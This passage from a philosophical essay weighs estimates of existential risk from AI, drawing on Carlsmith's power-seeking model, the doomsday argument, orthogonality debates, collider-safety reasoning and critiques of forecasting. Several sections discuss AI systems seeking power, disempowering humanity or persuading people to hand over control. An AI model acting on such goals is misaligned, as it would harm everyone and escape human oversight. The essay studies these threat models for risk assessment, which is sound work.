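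Carlsmith's figures also imply a chance that each premise is the first to fail: 35% for premise 1, 13% for premise 2, 31% for premise 3, 7% for premise 4, 8% for premise 5 and 0.3% for premise 6. These add up to about 95%, which leaves his total of 5%. Someone who says 1% needs only four more percentage points of doubt somewhere on that list. Carlsmith calls his own inputs unstable, so it would be odd to insist that this person know exactly where the extra doubt belongs.

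This shows only that the critic can be consistent. Anyone could make similar adjustments to reach almost any total, so the critic still needs a reason to believe the 1%.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is probably the clearest example of an argument that people reject without agreeing on what is wrong with it. The physicist Brandon Carter devised it in the early 1980s, and the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom later wrote about it at length. It uses almost no facts about the world. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion, and that someone who has looked at the known dangers gives the earlier end a 5% probability.

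This person reasons as if they were a random pick from all the people who will ever live. The chance of being the 100 billionth person born is one in 200 billion if there will be 200 billion people, and one in 200 trillion if there will be 200 trillion. Being about the 100 billionth person is therefore a thousand times more likely if humanity ends early. Multiplying the original odds of an early end, 5 to 95, by a thousand gives about 53 to 1, so the probability rises from 5% to 98%.

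Most people who hear the doomsday argument think it must contain a mistake, because learning one's place in the order of all human births shouldn't reveal so much about asteroids or nuclear war. But they disagree about what the mistake is.

- Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, objected to the starting probabilities. On a common version of his reply, a person should first take into account that they exist at all, which is a thousand times more likely if a thousand times as many people will live. That factor exactly cancels the other one, and the probability of an early end goes back to 5%.
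- Bostrom rejects this fix because it has an implausible result of its own. Imagine two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who used the fix could declare that theory almost certainly true before physicists ran a single experiment. Bostrom instead blames the choice of the group from which people imagine themselves picked. Nobody has shown that it must include everyone who will ever live, and with some narrower groups the doomsday conclusion doesn't follow.
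- Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, objects to the random pick itself. No process drew anybody's place in history out of a hat. He treats the idea that people's positions behave like random draws as an empirical claim, and argues that it fails when tested.

If Dieks is right, Bostrom has misdiagnosed the problem, and Bostrom thinks Dieks has. A reader who gives each of the three diagnoses a 30% chance of being correct, and thinks only one can be, is 90% confident that the argument fails but thinks each diagnosis is probably wrong. On the assumptions-only view, this reader would have to accept a 98% chance of early doom until one of the diagnoses was shown to be correct, and hardly anyone would do that.

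The disagreement has still been useful. Because people didn't believe the conclusion, they looked for the fault in the argument instead of just dismissing it, and their search produced rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence.

### Refuting an argument by a parallel case

One quick reply to the doomsday argument doesn't require identifying its error. A Roman could have used the same reasoning to predict that humanity would end after a few times as many births as there had been by then, and would have been wrong. In a refutation by parallel case like this one, a critic applies the same reasoning to something else, reaches an obviously false conclusion, and infers that the reasoning is faulty somewhere.

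The Roman case is a weak example because the doomsday argument gives only probabilities. Its defenders expect it to mislead the small share of people who happen to live early. Most people who ever live would reach a correct conclusion by using it, and one misled Roman doesn't show otherwise. A parallel case works best when the argument made a confident prediction that plainly failed.

In 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the usual argument for AI risk by applying its reasoning to corporations. The usual argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals and are more capable than humans, that these systems' goals will probably differ from human goals, and that more capable systems with the wrong goals will probably take control of the future. Corporations also pursue goals, and large ones can do things that no single person can. Their goals are not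 quite those of people in general. The same reasoning implies that corporations will ruin the future. Yet people have lived with corporations for centuries, and few would call them an existential threat, although they do a lot of harm.

This reply is stronger than a bare Moorean reply to the AI forecast because the critic relies on the record of corporations so far and doesn't have to claim any knowledge of what AI systems will do by 2070. Like other Moorean replies, it doesn't identify the false premise.

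A defender of the argument for AI risk can look for a relevant difference between AI and corporations. Nate Soares answered Grace that people can't be combined into a superintelligent corporation, but that if they could, it would need to be given the right values. Another difference is speed, since a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would have an advantage that a company can't get by hiring more staff. A corporation also consists of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order.

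Grace had anticipated such answers. She argued that if corporations are harmless because they are made of humans, or because they are not clever or coherent enough, the case for AI risk has to mention these things, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. That seems right, and it means the argument requires AI systems that are more capable than human organisations, rather than a single human, or that are free of the human staff who hold companies back. Somebody then has to estimate how likely such systems are.

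This objection partly applies to Carlsmith's model. A large corporation comes close to meeting his definition of an APS system because it outperforms the best individuals at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands fairly well how power would help it carry them out. But Carlsmith does not claim that such systems will inevitably take over. He assigns a 40% probability to premise 5, that their power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone, and the record of corporations is a reason to reconsider that figure. How much to lower it depends on how closely AI systems will resemble corporations, which also has to be forecast.

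Grace's reply also relies on the claim that corporations will not ruin the future. A defender of the AI argument could respond that corporations are still gaining power and may yet ruin it. That is much easier to believe than the claim that I don't have hands.

### Safety measures for a doomed climber

Philosophers sometimes present an argument whose conclusion they find hard to accept. Cappelen and Hawthorne, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, did this with Josh Dever in *AI Safety*. They describe a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Refusing would be kinder, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall from higher up would kill her.

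They then apply the same reasoning to AI.

1. A safety failure will certainly occur at some point. By a failure they mean something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. With safety measures, the first failure can be expected to come later, when AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

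Cappelen and colleagues offer an argument that people should not make AI safer. They write that much interesting philosophy consists of apparently sound reasoning to a highly implausible conclusion, and they present this argument in that spirit. They see the implausibility as a reason to look for a faulty premise, but they say that anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant still has to decide which premise to give up.

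The paper considers three replies. Optimists reject premise 1 because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators reject premise 2 because people can limit the damage from a failure, as a net would protect the climber. Holists reject premise 3 because safety measures may have benefits that a comparison of first failures leaves out. For example, people may learn more from a more serious accident. The paper raises difficulties for all three replies. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes get ahead.

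The paper also considers sterilising surgical instruments and using checklists in aircraft maintenance. If its argument implied that these were wrong too, that would be a reason to doubt the argument. The paper's reply is that these measures don't obviously make the instruments or the aircraft more dangerous over time, so premises 2 and 3 don't apply. Grace asked for this kind of answer, in which the difference between the cases is one that the argument itself mentions.

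In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues allow mixed replies, in which a person gives some credence to each of the three. Suppose a reader is sure of premise 4 and gives the conclusion a probability of 5%. By the summed-doubt rule, the reader's doubts about the other three premises must total at least 0.95, or about 0.32 each if divided equally. Each premise would then have a probability of about 68%, so the reader could think that each reply is probably wrong and still reject the conclusion. But this works only if the premises are almost never false together. If they are independent, the probability of each must fall to about 37%, and the reader has to think that each reply is more likely right than wrong. A critic who spreads doubt over several premises should check whether they are independent or almost never false together.

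### Distrusting arguments one cannot refute

Moore trusted his comparison of plausibility, but some people have reason not to trust their own judgement of arguments at all. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) recalls a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that people should accept the conclusion of a valid argument, however unwelcome it is. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that this would be a terrible idea.

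His reason was that a good arguer can make a false claim convincing to anyone who knows less about the subject. He learned this from reading pseudohistory. He was convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between the planets, then by a rebuttal, and then by a reply to the rebuttal. After several rounds of this with different pseudohistorians, he concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in that field, and he went back to what most historians believe. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and thinks most people are right to have it about most subjects.

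Kelly's two explanations show why this is reasonable. Failing to find a flaw in an argument is evidence for it only if the reader would probably have found one in a bad argument. A reader who overlooks the flaw in 30% of bad arguments learns something from finding none. Alexander overlooked the flaws practically every time when he read about Velikovsky's planets, so he learned almost nothing from finding none and should have kept his original opinion.

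He applies this to the doomsday argument too. He says he has never heard a coherent argument against it and has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

Alexander's attitude supports a much weaker conclusion than Moore's reply does. Moore concluded that the argument against time was unsound, while a reader who takes Alexander's advice concludes only that they can't tell whether an argument is sound, and falls back on the experts or on what they believed before. This works well for ancient history, because historians agree about Velikovsky. But reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave total estimates ranging from 0.00002% to 65%, so a reader who falls back on them gets no particular number. If everyone adopted Alexander's attitude, nobody would change their mind when a strange argument happened to be right. Experts also can't rely on it, because they are supposed to be able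 to find the flaw.

### Why a forecast is weaker than a Moorean certainty

How much an implausible conclusion should lower someone's confidence in the premises depends on how implausible it is and why. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 90% to each of three independent premises, has separate grounds for some credence in the conclusion, and then notices that the premises entail it. They have to rule out every case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false, then scale up the probabilities of the remaining cases so that they add up to 100%.

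| Credence in the conclusion before | Credence in the conclusion after | Credence in each premise after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 63% |
| 5% | 16% | 67% |
| 20% | 48% | 76% |
| 50% | 79% | 84% |

The top row is close to Moore's situation, because the conclusion stays incredible and nearly all of the change is a drop in the probability of the premises. In the 20% row, each premise loses 14 points, but the probability of the conclusion more than doubles. A critic who started at 20% and stayed there would be treating an ordinary opinion as if it were as certain as Moore's belief that he has hands.

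The critic can also use the calculation to partly answer Carlsmith's question about which premise to change. The doubt about each premise grows by the same factor. If the three premises had started at 99%, 90% and 80%, and the conclusion at 20%, the premises would end at 98%, 77% and 53%. The premise that was already the least probable loses the most probability, even though the critic has found nothing new wrong with it.

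But the critic's grounds for doubting the conclusion must not already depend on rejecting the assumptions. Lycan illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Barry Stroud. A duke has been murdered in a country house. An apprentice detective gets a list of everyone in the house from the duke's secretary, rules out all but the butler, and announces that he knows the butler did it. His master points out that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice can't answer that the list must be complete because he knows the butler did it, since his only reason for blaming the butler was the list. Stroud thought Moore was in the same position. Lycan disagrees about Moore, but the apprentice's mistake is easy to make about AI.

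If someone finds 5% too high because AI systems are tools and tools don't seek power, they are doubting Carlsmith's premise 4. The doubt may be a good one, but it belongs in the probability given to premise 4, and using it again as evidence against the total would count it twice. If someone instead finds 5% too high because confident predictions of the end of the world have a poor record, their reason doesn't depend on any of the premises. Whether that record, or anything else outside the model, is good evidence is a separate question. Carlsmith also says he had already tried to include some general doubts of this kind in his inputs, so this reason may be partly counted already.

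Even with separate grounds, a forecast about a new technology in 2070 is less secure than Moore's belief that he had eaten breakfast, which rested on memory. Experts have also been badly wrong in calling ideas in their own field absurd. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". By his own account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same month, after reading about Rutherford's speech.

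Lycan's defence of Moore doesn't cover these forecasts either. He says that we should not give up a common-sense belief because of a bare metaphysical premise, but that we must give it up when evidence contradicts it, as people did when astronomers showed that the Earth moves. Most premises in arguments about AI risk are claims about what engineers can build, what companies want and how AI systems behave. There is evidence on all of these, though on some it is limited.

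Moorean certainties are also beliefs that practically everyone shares, whereas some people find 5% absurdly low and others find it absurdly high. They can't both be right, so finding the number absurd is not, by itself, a reliable sign of which way it is wrong.

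## The view that doubt can attach to the argument as a whole

A person can distrust an estimate simply because careful people make mistakes, including some that nobody has caught yet. This doubt does not require changing any of the estimate's inputs or, unlike a Moorean reply, finding its total absurd. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) expressed this idea as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* to assess how far to trust physicists who had calculated that a new particle collider would almost certainly not destroy the Earth.

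### What a reported probability leaves out

Suppose scientists calculate that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability only if the scientists' argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

The scientists have supplied P(X given A), and the reader has to estimate the other probabilities in the formula. In the paper's example, the argument looks solid, so the reader puts the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. The reader thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, for a total of just over one in a million. This is a thousand times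 the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

The same applies if they call the catastrophe impossible. That means P(X given A) is zero, but P(X) can still be above zero.

Ord and colleagues cite data on retractions to show that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not too pessimistic. Journals in a large medical database had retracted only about one paper in 16,000, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious error is presumably higher still, since many flawed papers are never retracted. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a medical paper is not much like a safety report on a collider, and even less like a forecast about AI.

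Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that doubt about an argument could, in general, lower the estimated risk just as well as raise it. But doubt raises an estimate of one in a billion, because practically any other probability is higher. Likewise, it lowers an estimate of 99.9999%.

The argument for raising a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million might itself be flawed. But even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the reported figure is right, the remaining 10% chance that one in a million is right gives a total risk of about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

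### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts. The background theory has to be adequate, the model has to represent the situation well enough, and the calculations have to be correct. So

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculation).

Someone who is 90% confident of each part should trust the whole argument only about 73%.

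Capable people have made all three kinds of error. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody knew about radioactivity then, so his estimate left out the heat it produces, which was a failure of theory. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out one type of lithium's contribution to the explosion. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

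The multiplication in Carlsmith's estimate takes a minute to check. Most of the doubt is about the theory, such as the idea that agents with many different goals will seek power, and about the model, meaning the choice of premises and the routes to catastrophe they leave out.

### The dispute over particle colliders

Critics of two colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, worried about three disasters. Collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They might create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. Or they might tip empty space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

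Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause the same kind of collision all the time, often at higher energies, and have not destroyed the Moon. One influential analysis used this reasoning to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year of running RHIC. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in it. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the analysis's upper limit for the risk.

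The safety case for RHIC contained an error. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if collisions often destroyed planets, all observers would live on planets that had survived. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues rightly present this as a case of experts missing a flaw for years. It also shows that P(X given not-A) can be very small, since the argument was flawed but the danger was still negligible by the corrected calculation.

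The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the LHC used a better method, making three arguments in sequence. First, several theories imply that any black hole the LHC produced would evaporate at once. If it didn't, current physics suggests that it would keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got stuck inside the Earth and other bodies, which have survived. And if black holes were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail, so the three together are much more reliable than any one of them.

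Ord and colleagues still wanted stronger assurance that the LHC was safe. If people would accept a thousand expected deaths from running it, and 6.5 billion lives are at stake, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk of disaster if it is, has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, the risk given a flaw has to be under 0.15%. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative, but they thought nobody had justified a risk that low.

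A physicist could fairly answer that 0.15% is much too high, because most mistakes in a safety report have nothing to do with whether the Earth is in danger. Ord and colleagues make a similar point in response to the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody can prove a dropped pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. So they too rely on a judgement about mechanisms when they estimate the risk of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. The LHC's years of safe operation since then settle very little, because someone who feared a 0.15% risk would also have expected the Earth to survive.

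### Applying the formula to a 5% estimate

For Carlsmith's estimate, A in the formula has to mean that his reasoning about the risk is good enough for 5% to be the right number. It can't mean that all six of his premises are true, because 5% is the probability he gave to that.

Suppose a reader gives this a 70% probability and thinks the risk is only 0.5% if the reasoning is bad. The total is

0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 0.5% = 3.65%.

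The reader has lowered the estimate by more than a quarter without disputing any premise. But the same 70% trust can also raise it, depending on the fallback figure, which is what the reader believes the risk to be if the reasoning fails.

| Fallback figure | Total with 70% trust in the argument | Total with 95% trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.65% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 5.75% |
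| 50% | 18.5% | 7.25% |

None of these totals is close to a thousand times the original. Ord and colleagues say that the correction matters most for tiny probabilities, and that a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%. Pointing out that people make mistakes therefore gives little support to a critic who thinks 5% is wildly wrong. To get from 5% down to 1%, a critic with a fallback figure of 0.5% has to give the argument only about an 11% chance of being sound. Even with a fallback figure of zero, that chance can be at most 20%. To get up to 50%, a critic has to give the argument at least a 47% chance of being unsound, even if catastrophe is certain whenever it is. Someone who says that a careful argument is probably unsound should expect people to ask where it fails.

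### Where the fallback figure could come from

Two readers can agree on the 70% and still reach very different totals. If one has a fallback figure of 80% and the other has one of practically zero, their totals are 27.5% and 3.5%. They disagree only about what to believe without Carlsmith's argument. This is close to the dispute between Carlsmith and Bensinger, though a critic who states both numbers has at least given other people something to examine.

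The natural fallback for a reader who doubts the whole argument is whatever they believed before seeing it. This works if that belief had a separate basis. But many people who worry about AI got theirs from older versions of the same argument, which might well share any flaw in Carlsmith's reasoning.

Another argument for the same conclusion could supply the figure, just as the second argument about black holes applied if the first one failed. It must still hold despite whatever was wrong with the first. *AI Survival Stories* counts ways for humanity to be saved, so its argument would still hold if Carlsmith had left out a route to catastrophe. But it would be undermined as much as his model if powerful AI systems turned out not to conflict with humans at all.

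A reader might also judge an estimate against the frequency of comparable disasters, but would first have to decide which disasters are comparable and whether their frequency should count against a model at all.

The risk estimate to fall back on if the argument fails also depends on how it fails. Carlsmith's reasoning could be unsound because he missed several routes to catastrophe, which would put the risk above 5%, or because AI systems have no tendency to seek power, which would put it far below. A single fallback figure has to average over these cases, so a reader who suspects one in particular should probably say which.

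Carlsmith's inputs already include some of his general doubts, so a reader who gives his argument only 70% trust may be counting those doubts twice. His inputs can't cover all of the remaining 30%, because, as Ord and colleagues note, an argument can allow for errors in its parts but never fully for the chance that it fails as a whole.

### The charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning

Other critics do not dispute the inputs but point to a particular fault in the argument's structure, such as an invalid step. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find such a step in what they call the standard argument for AI risk, which is much shorter than Carlsmith's.

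1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

These premises are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, a machine could be far cleverer than any human and have no goal except making as many paperclips as possible, and it might use up the Earth and everyone on it to do so.

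Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the argument is invalid.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If the machine has general intelligence, it should be able to think about its goals and give up bad ones, as people sometimes do, and then the second premise looks false. If it has only instrumental intelligence, it may resemble today's game-playing programs, which are unbeatable at chess or Go but have no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon doubt that such a machine could escape human control, so the first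 premise becomes questionable.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could think about ethics. But if an AI built to make paperclips considered whether to protect ecosystems instead, it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard would be the number of paperclips. By that standard, it would nearly always do better to keep its present goal. It could fully understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and still have no reason to care.

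Häggström allows some exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might offer a paperclip-maximizing AI a huge number of paperclips to adopt a new goal, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses. Changing its goal would then be the maximizer's best way to get paperclips.

He also admits that his reply assumes an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he is defending. The assumption would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls the combination a tall order. Even if all three are true, humans might not be safe. If the true morality requires only maximising pleasure, a superintelligent AI might replace human beings with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

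His conclusion has the same form as the formula in *Probing the Improbable*. He is unsure whether the tall order is true, so he lets that possibility lower his estimate of the risk, but not to zero. For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 10% if the standard argument works and 1% if the tall order is true, and gives the tall order a 20% chance. Their overall estimate is 8.2%. Someone who is only partly convinced by an objection to an argument's validity therefore makes a modest correction, even though such an objection sounds decisive.

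Even someone fully convinced that the argument is invalid still needs an estimate of the risk that remains. Cannon writes in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post about the paper, that AI may still be an existential risk if the argument is invalid. A reader there objected that few people who worry about AI claim that a superintelligent system *would* be out of control, only that it *could* be or that the chance is unacceptably high. In reply, the paper's side conceded that the argument might not need the stronger claim and would then be structured differently. Another reader observed that humans have general intelligence and still pursue wildly different goals for decades, from proving Fermat's Last Theorem to exterminating whole peoples.

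That last point seems to me the hardest for Müller and Cannon to answer. AI can be dangerous if reflection doesn't reliably turn bad goals into good ones, and human history gives little hope that it does. The argument also requires only that some dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and that people might build them, not that every level of intelligence can go with every goal.

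Their charge is even weaker against Carlsmith, who defines APS systems by what they can do and doesn't rely on the word "intelligence". It is reasonable to ask whether such a system would rethink its goals, but the answer bears on the probabilities of premises 3 and 4.

Other critics reject the orthogonality thesis itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values. Living things evolved to perceive and learn what they needed to survive, so their intelligence was always tied to what mattered to them. This is a reason to expect intelligent systems to have values of some kind, but a much weaker reason to expect those values to be good for humans, since evolution also produced animals that kill humans, such as tigers.

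### Whether catastrophe or alignment comes first

Carlsmith's model covers whether each step will happen by 2070, but not the order of events within that period. The order could matter because a catastrophe may never happen if people find a dependable way to align AI first.

The health economist who put the risk from AI at about 1.6% also built a model to test this. The economist compares Carlsmith's steps to a hurdles race with one runner, who either clears every hurdle or doesn't. The economist's version has three runners, and the first to finish decides the outcome: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment so complete that the danger ends, or an unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

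The data came from a 2022 survey of 42 people, most of them readers of websites where AI risk is a common topic. They gave probabilities for steps much like Carlsmith's, and dates by which they expected various events. The economist fixed each probability at its average so that only the structure would change, then simulated the race thousands of times with dates drawn at random from the survey answers. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% with one runner and 6.7% with three.

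The median answers put a catastrophe, if one happens, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, the solution always arrives a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and their answers carry some weight in the race.

The economist doesn't claim that the second model is better in every way. Part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is less reassuring than it looks, because it reflects the chance that another disaster happens before an AI catastrophe does. The model also treats alignment as a single event that permanently removes the danger, which the economist concedes may be too simple. And if respondents had already allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe, the model counts that solution twice.

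Other changes to the structure of Carlsmith's model could raise the estimated risk. The economist points out that the model, as used here, covers only one powerful AI system. If people keep building such systems, each new one will have to be contained too.

A critic with a second model can apply the formula from *Probing the Improbable* more easily, because they can use that model to estimate the risk if the first model has the wrong structure, instead of guessing. Someone who gives the race a 40% chance of being the right structure, and the single runner 60%, gets a total risk of about 8.6%.

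### Which average to take

The economist's 1.6% came from an earlier analysis of the same survey. To get it, the economist picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each question, and multiplied the answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more.

Many of the products are low because a single low answer pulls the product down and no high answer can raise it again. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that product unchanged.

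The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was 9.65%. The economist got the headline figure of 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back into a probability. The drop to 1.6% comes entirely from this choice of average, not from taking account of uncertainty. When the answers are drawn independently, the average product equals the product of the average answers. Multiplying the average answers gives 9.7% without a simulation.

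The choice of mean matters to anyone who has to plan. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the ordinary mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean is about 1%. In 10,000 worlds, half with each level of risk, about 500 of the dangerous worlds and 5 of the safer ones would end in catastrophe. Someone who planned for 1% would have expected 100 catastrophes instead of 505. Several readers therefore objected that decisions depend on the ordinary mean. The geometric mean gives the wrong answer to someone deciding how much to pay to prevent a catastrophe, or at what odds to bet on one.

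The economist replied that they only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds and that either average could be defended. This is partly right, because forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds to combine different people's opinions on one question, and by some tests it predicts better than the ordinary mean. If 10% and 0.1% are two forecasters' opinions, settling near 1% may be sensible. But the economist also concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. In doing so, they treat the survey answers as a set of worlds we might be in, and the ordinary mean is the right average for that interpretation.

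The economist's main reply, which is more persuasive, was that no single number is good enough. A house might seem to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder explains that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, and that those have a 50% chance of fire while the rest have a 1% chance. Because of this spread, the owner should first find out who did the wiring, which the average alone didn't suggest. Similarly, the economist wants funders to spend more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low. They can still use the ordinary mean for decisions they have to make before they know.

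Another problem is that the method mixes different people's answers. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Their totals are one in a million and about 94%, which average 47%. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from either person, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the resulting sets contain several low answers. But the two people probably disagree about one big thing, such as how controllable AI is, so whoever is right about one step is likely to be right about the others.

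The survey showed a milder version of this. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.65% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%, although gaps in the data may account for some of the difference. The geometric mean was also very sensitive to extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised it to about 7%.

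## The view that the number is not a finding and needs no rebuttal

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe that have no evidence behind them. They give the example of two people announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Most people would ask for the evidence instead of offering a better figure, and if there was none they would ignore the 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers making forecasts of AI catastrophe or companies using them. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that it can't give any if the forecaster was guessing.

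### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and they think all three fail for AI catastrophe.

The first is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but a forecaster could have classed it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference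 classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these cases shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They concede that forecasts of AI risk differ from other forecasts only in degree.

The second route is deduction from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Researchers have also calculated how much computing power human-level AI would need, but their calculations assume that it needs about as much as a brain and don't address loss of control.

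That leaves subjective judgement. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on short-range questions) put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as AI persuading people to give it control of critical systems.

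Carlsmith's estimate belongs in this last group. His multiplication is deductive, but the six figures he multiplies are his own judgements. The objection applies to some of them more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on a particular test, because forecasters can build up a record on them. Premise 5, that power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity, is nothing like such a milestone. Premise 1, that people will be able to build APS systems, is fairly close to one, although it would have to be defined much more tightly.

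### Whether a track record could help

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a forecast but has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a record is not a good reason for trust when the event is rare. In their calculation, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another also knows it but never says less than 1%. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore exaggerate small risks for a lifetime without being found out.

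The numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with probabilities below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because if they were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no events.

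But a record on 300 other unlikely events would be little evidence about AI unless those events resembled an AI takeover, so the main difficulty here is again the reference-class problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because the people who want governments to restrict AI rely on high estimates. They think those people must answer the charge of bias.

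### Who has to justify what

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a critic doesn't have to answer Carlsmith's question about which premise to change. Someone can say that nothing supports 40% for premise 3 without claiming that 10% would be better. Anyone who demands a replacement is assuming that the 40% should be accepted until somebody improves on it, but there is no reason to accept a guess by default.

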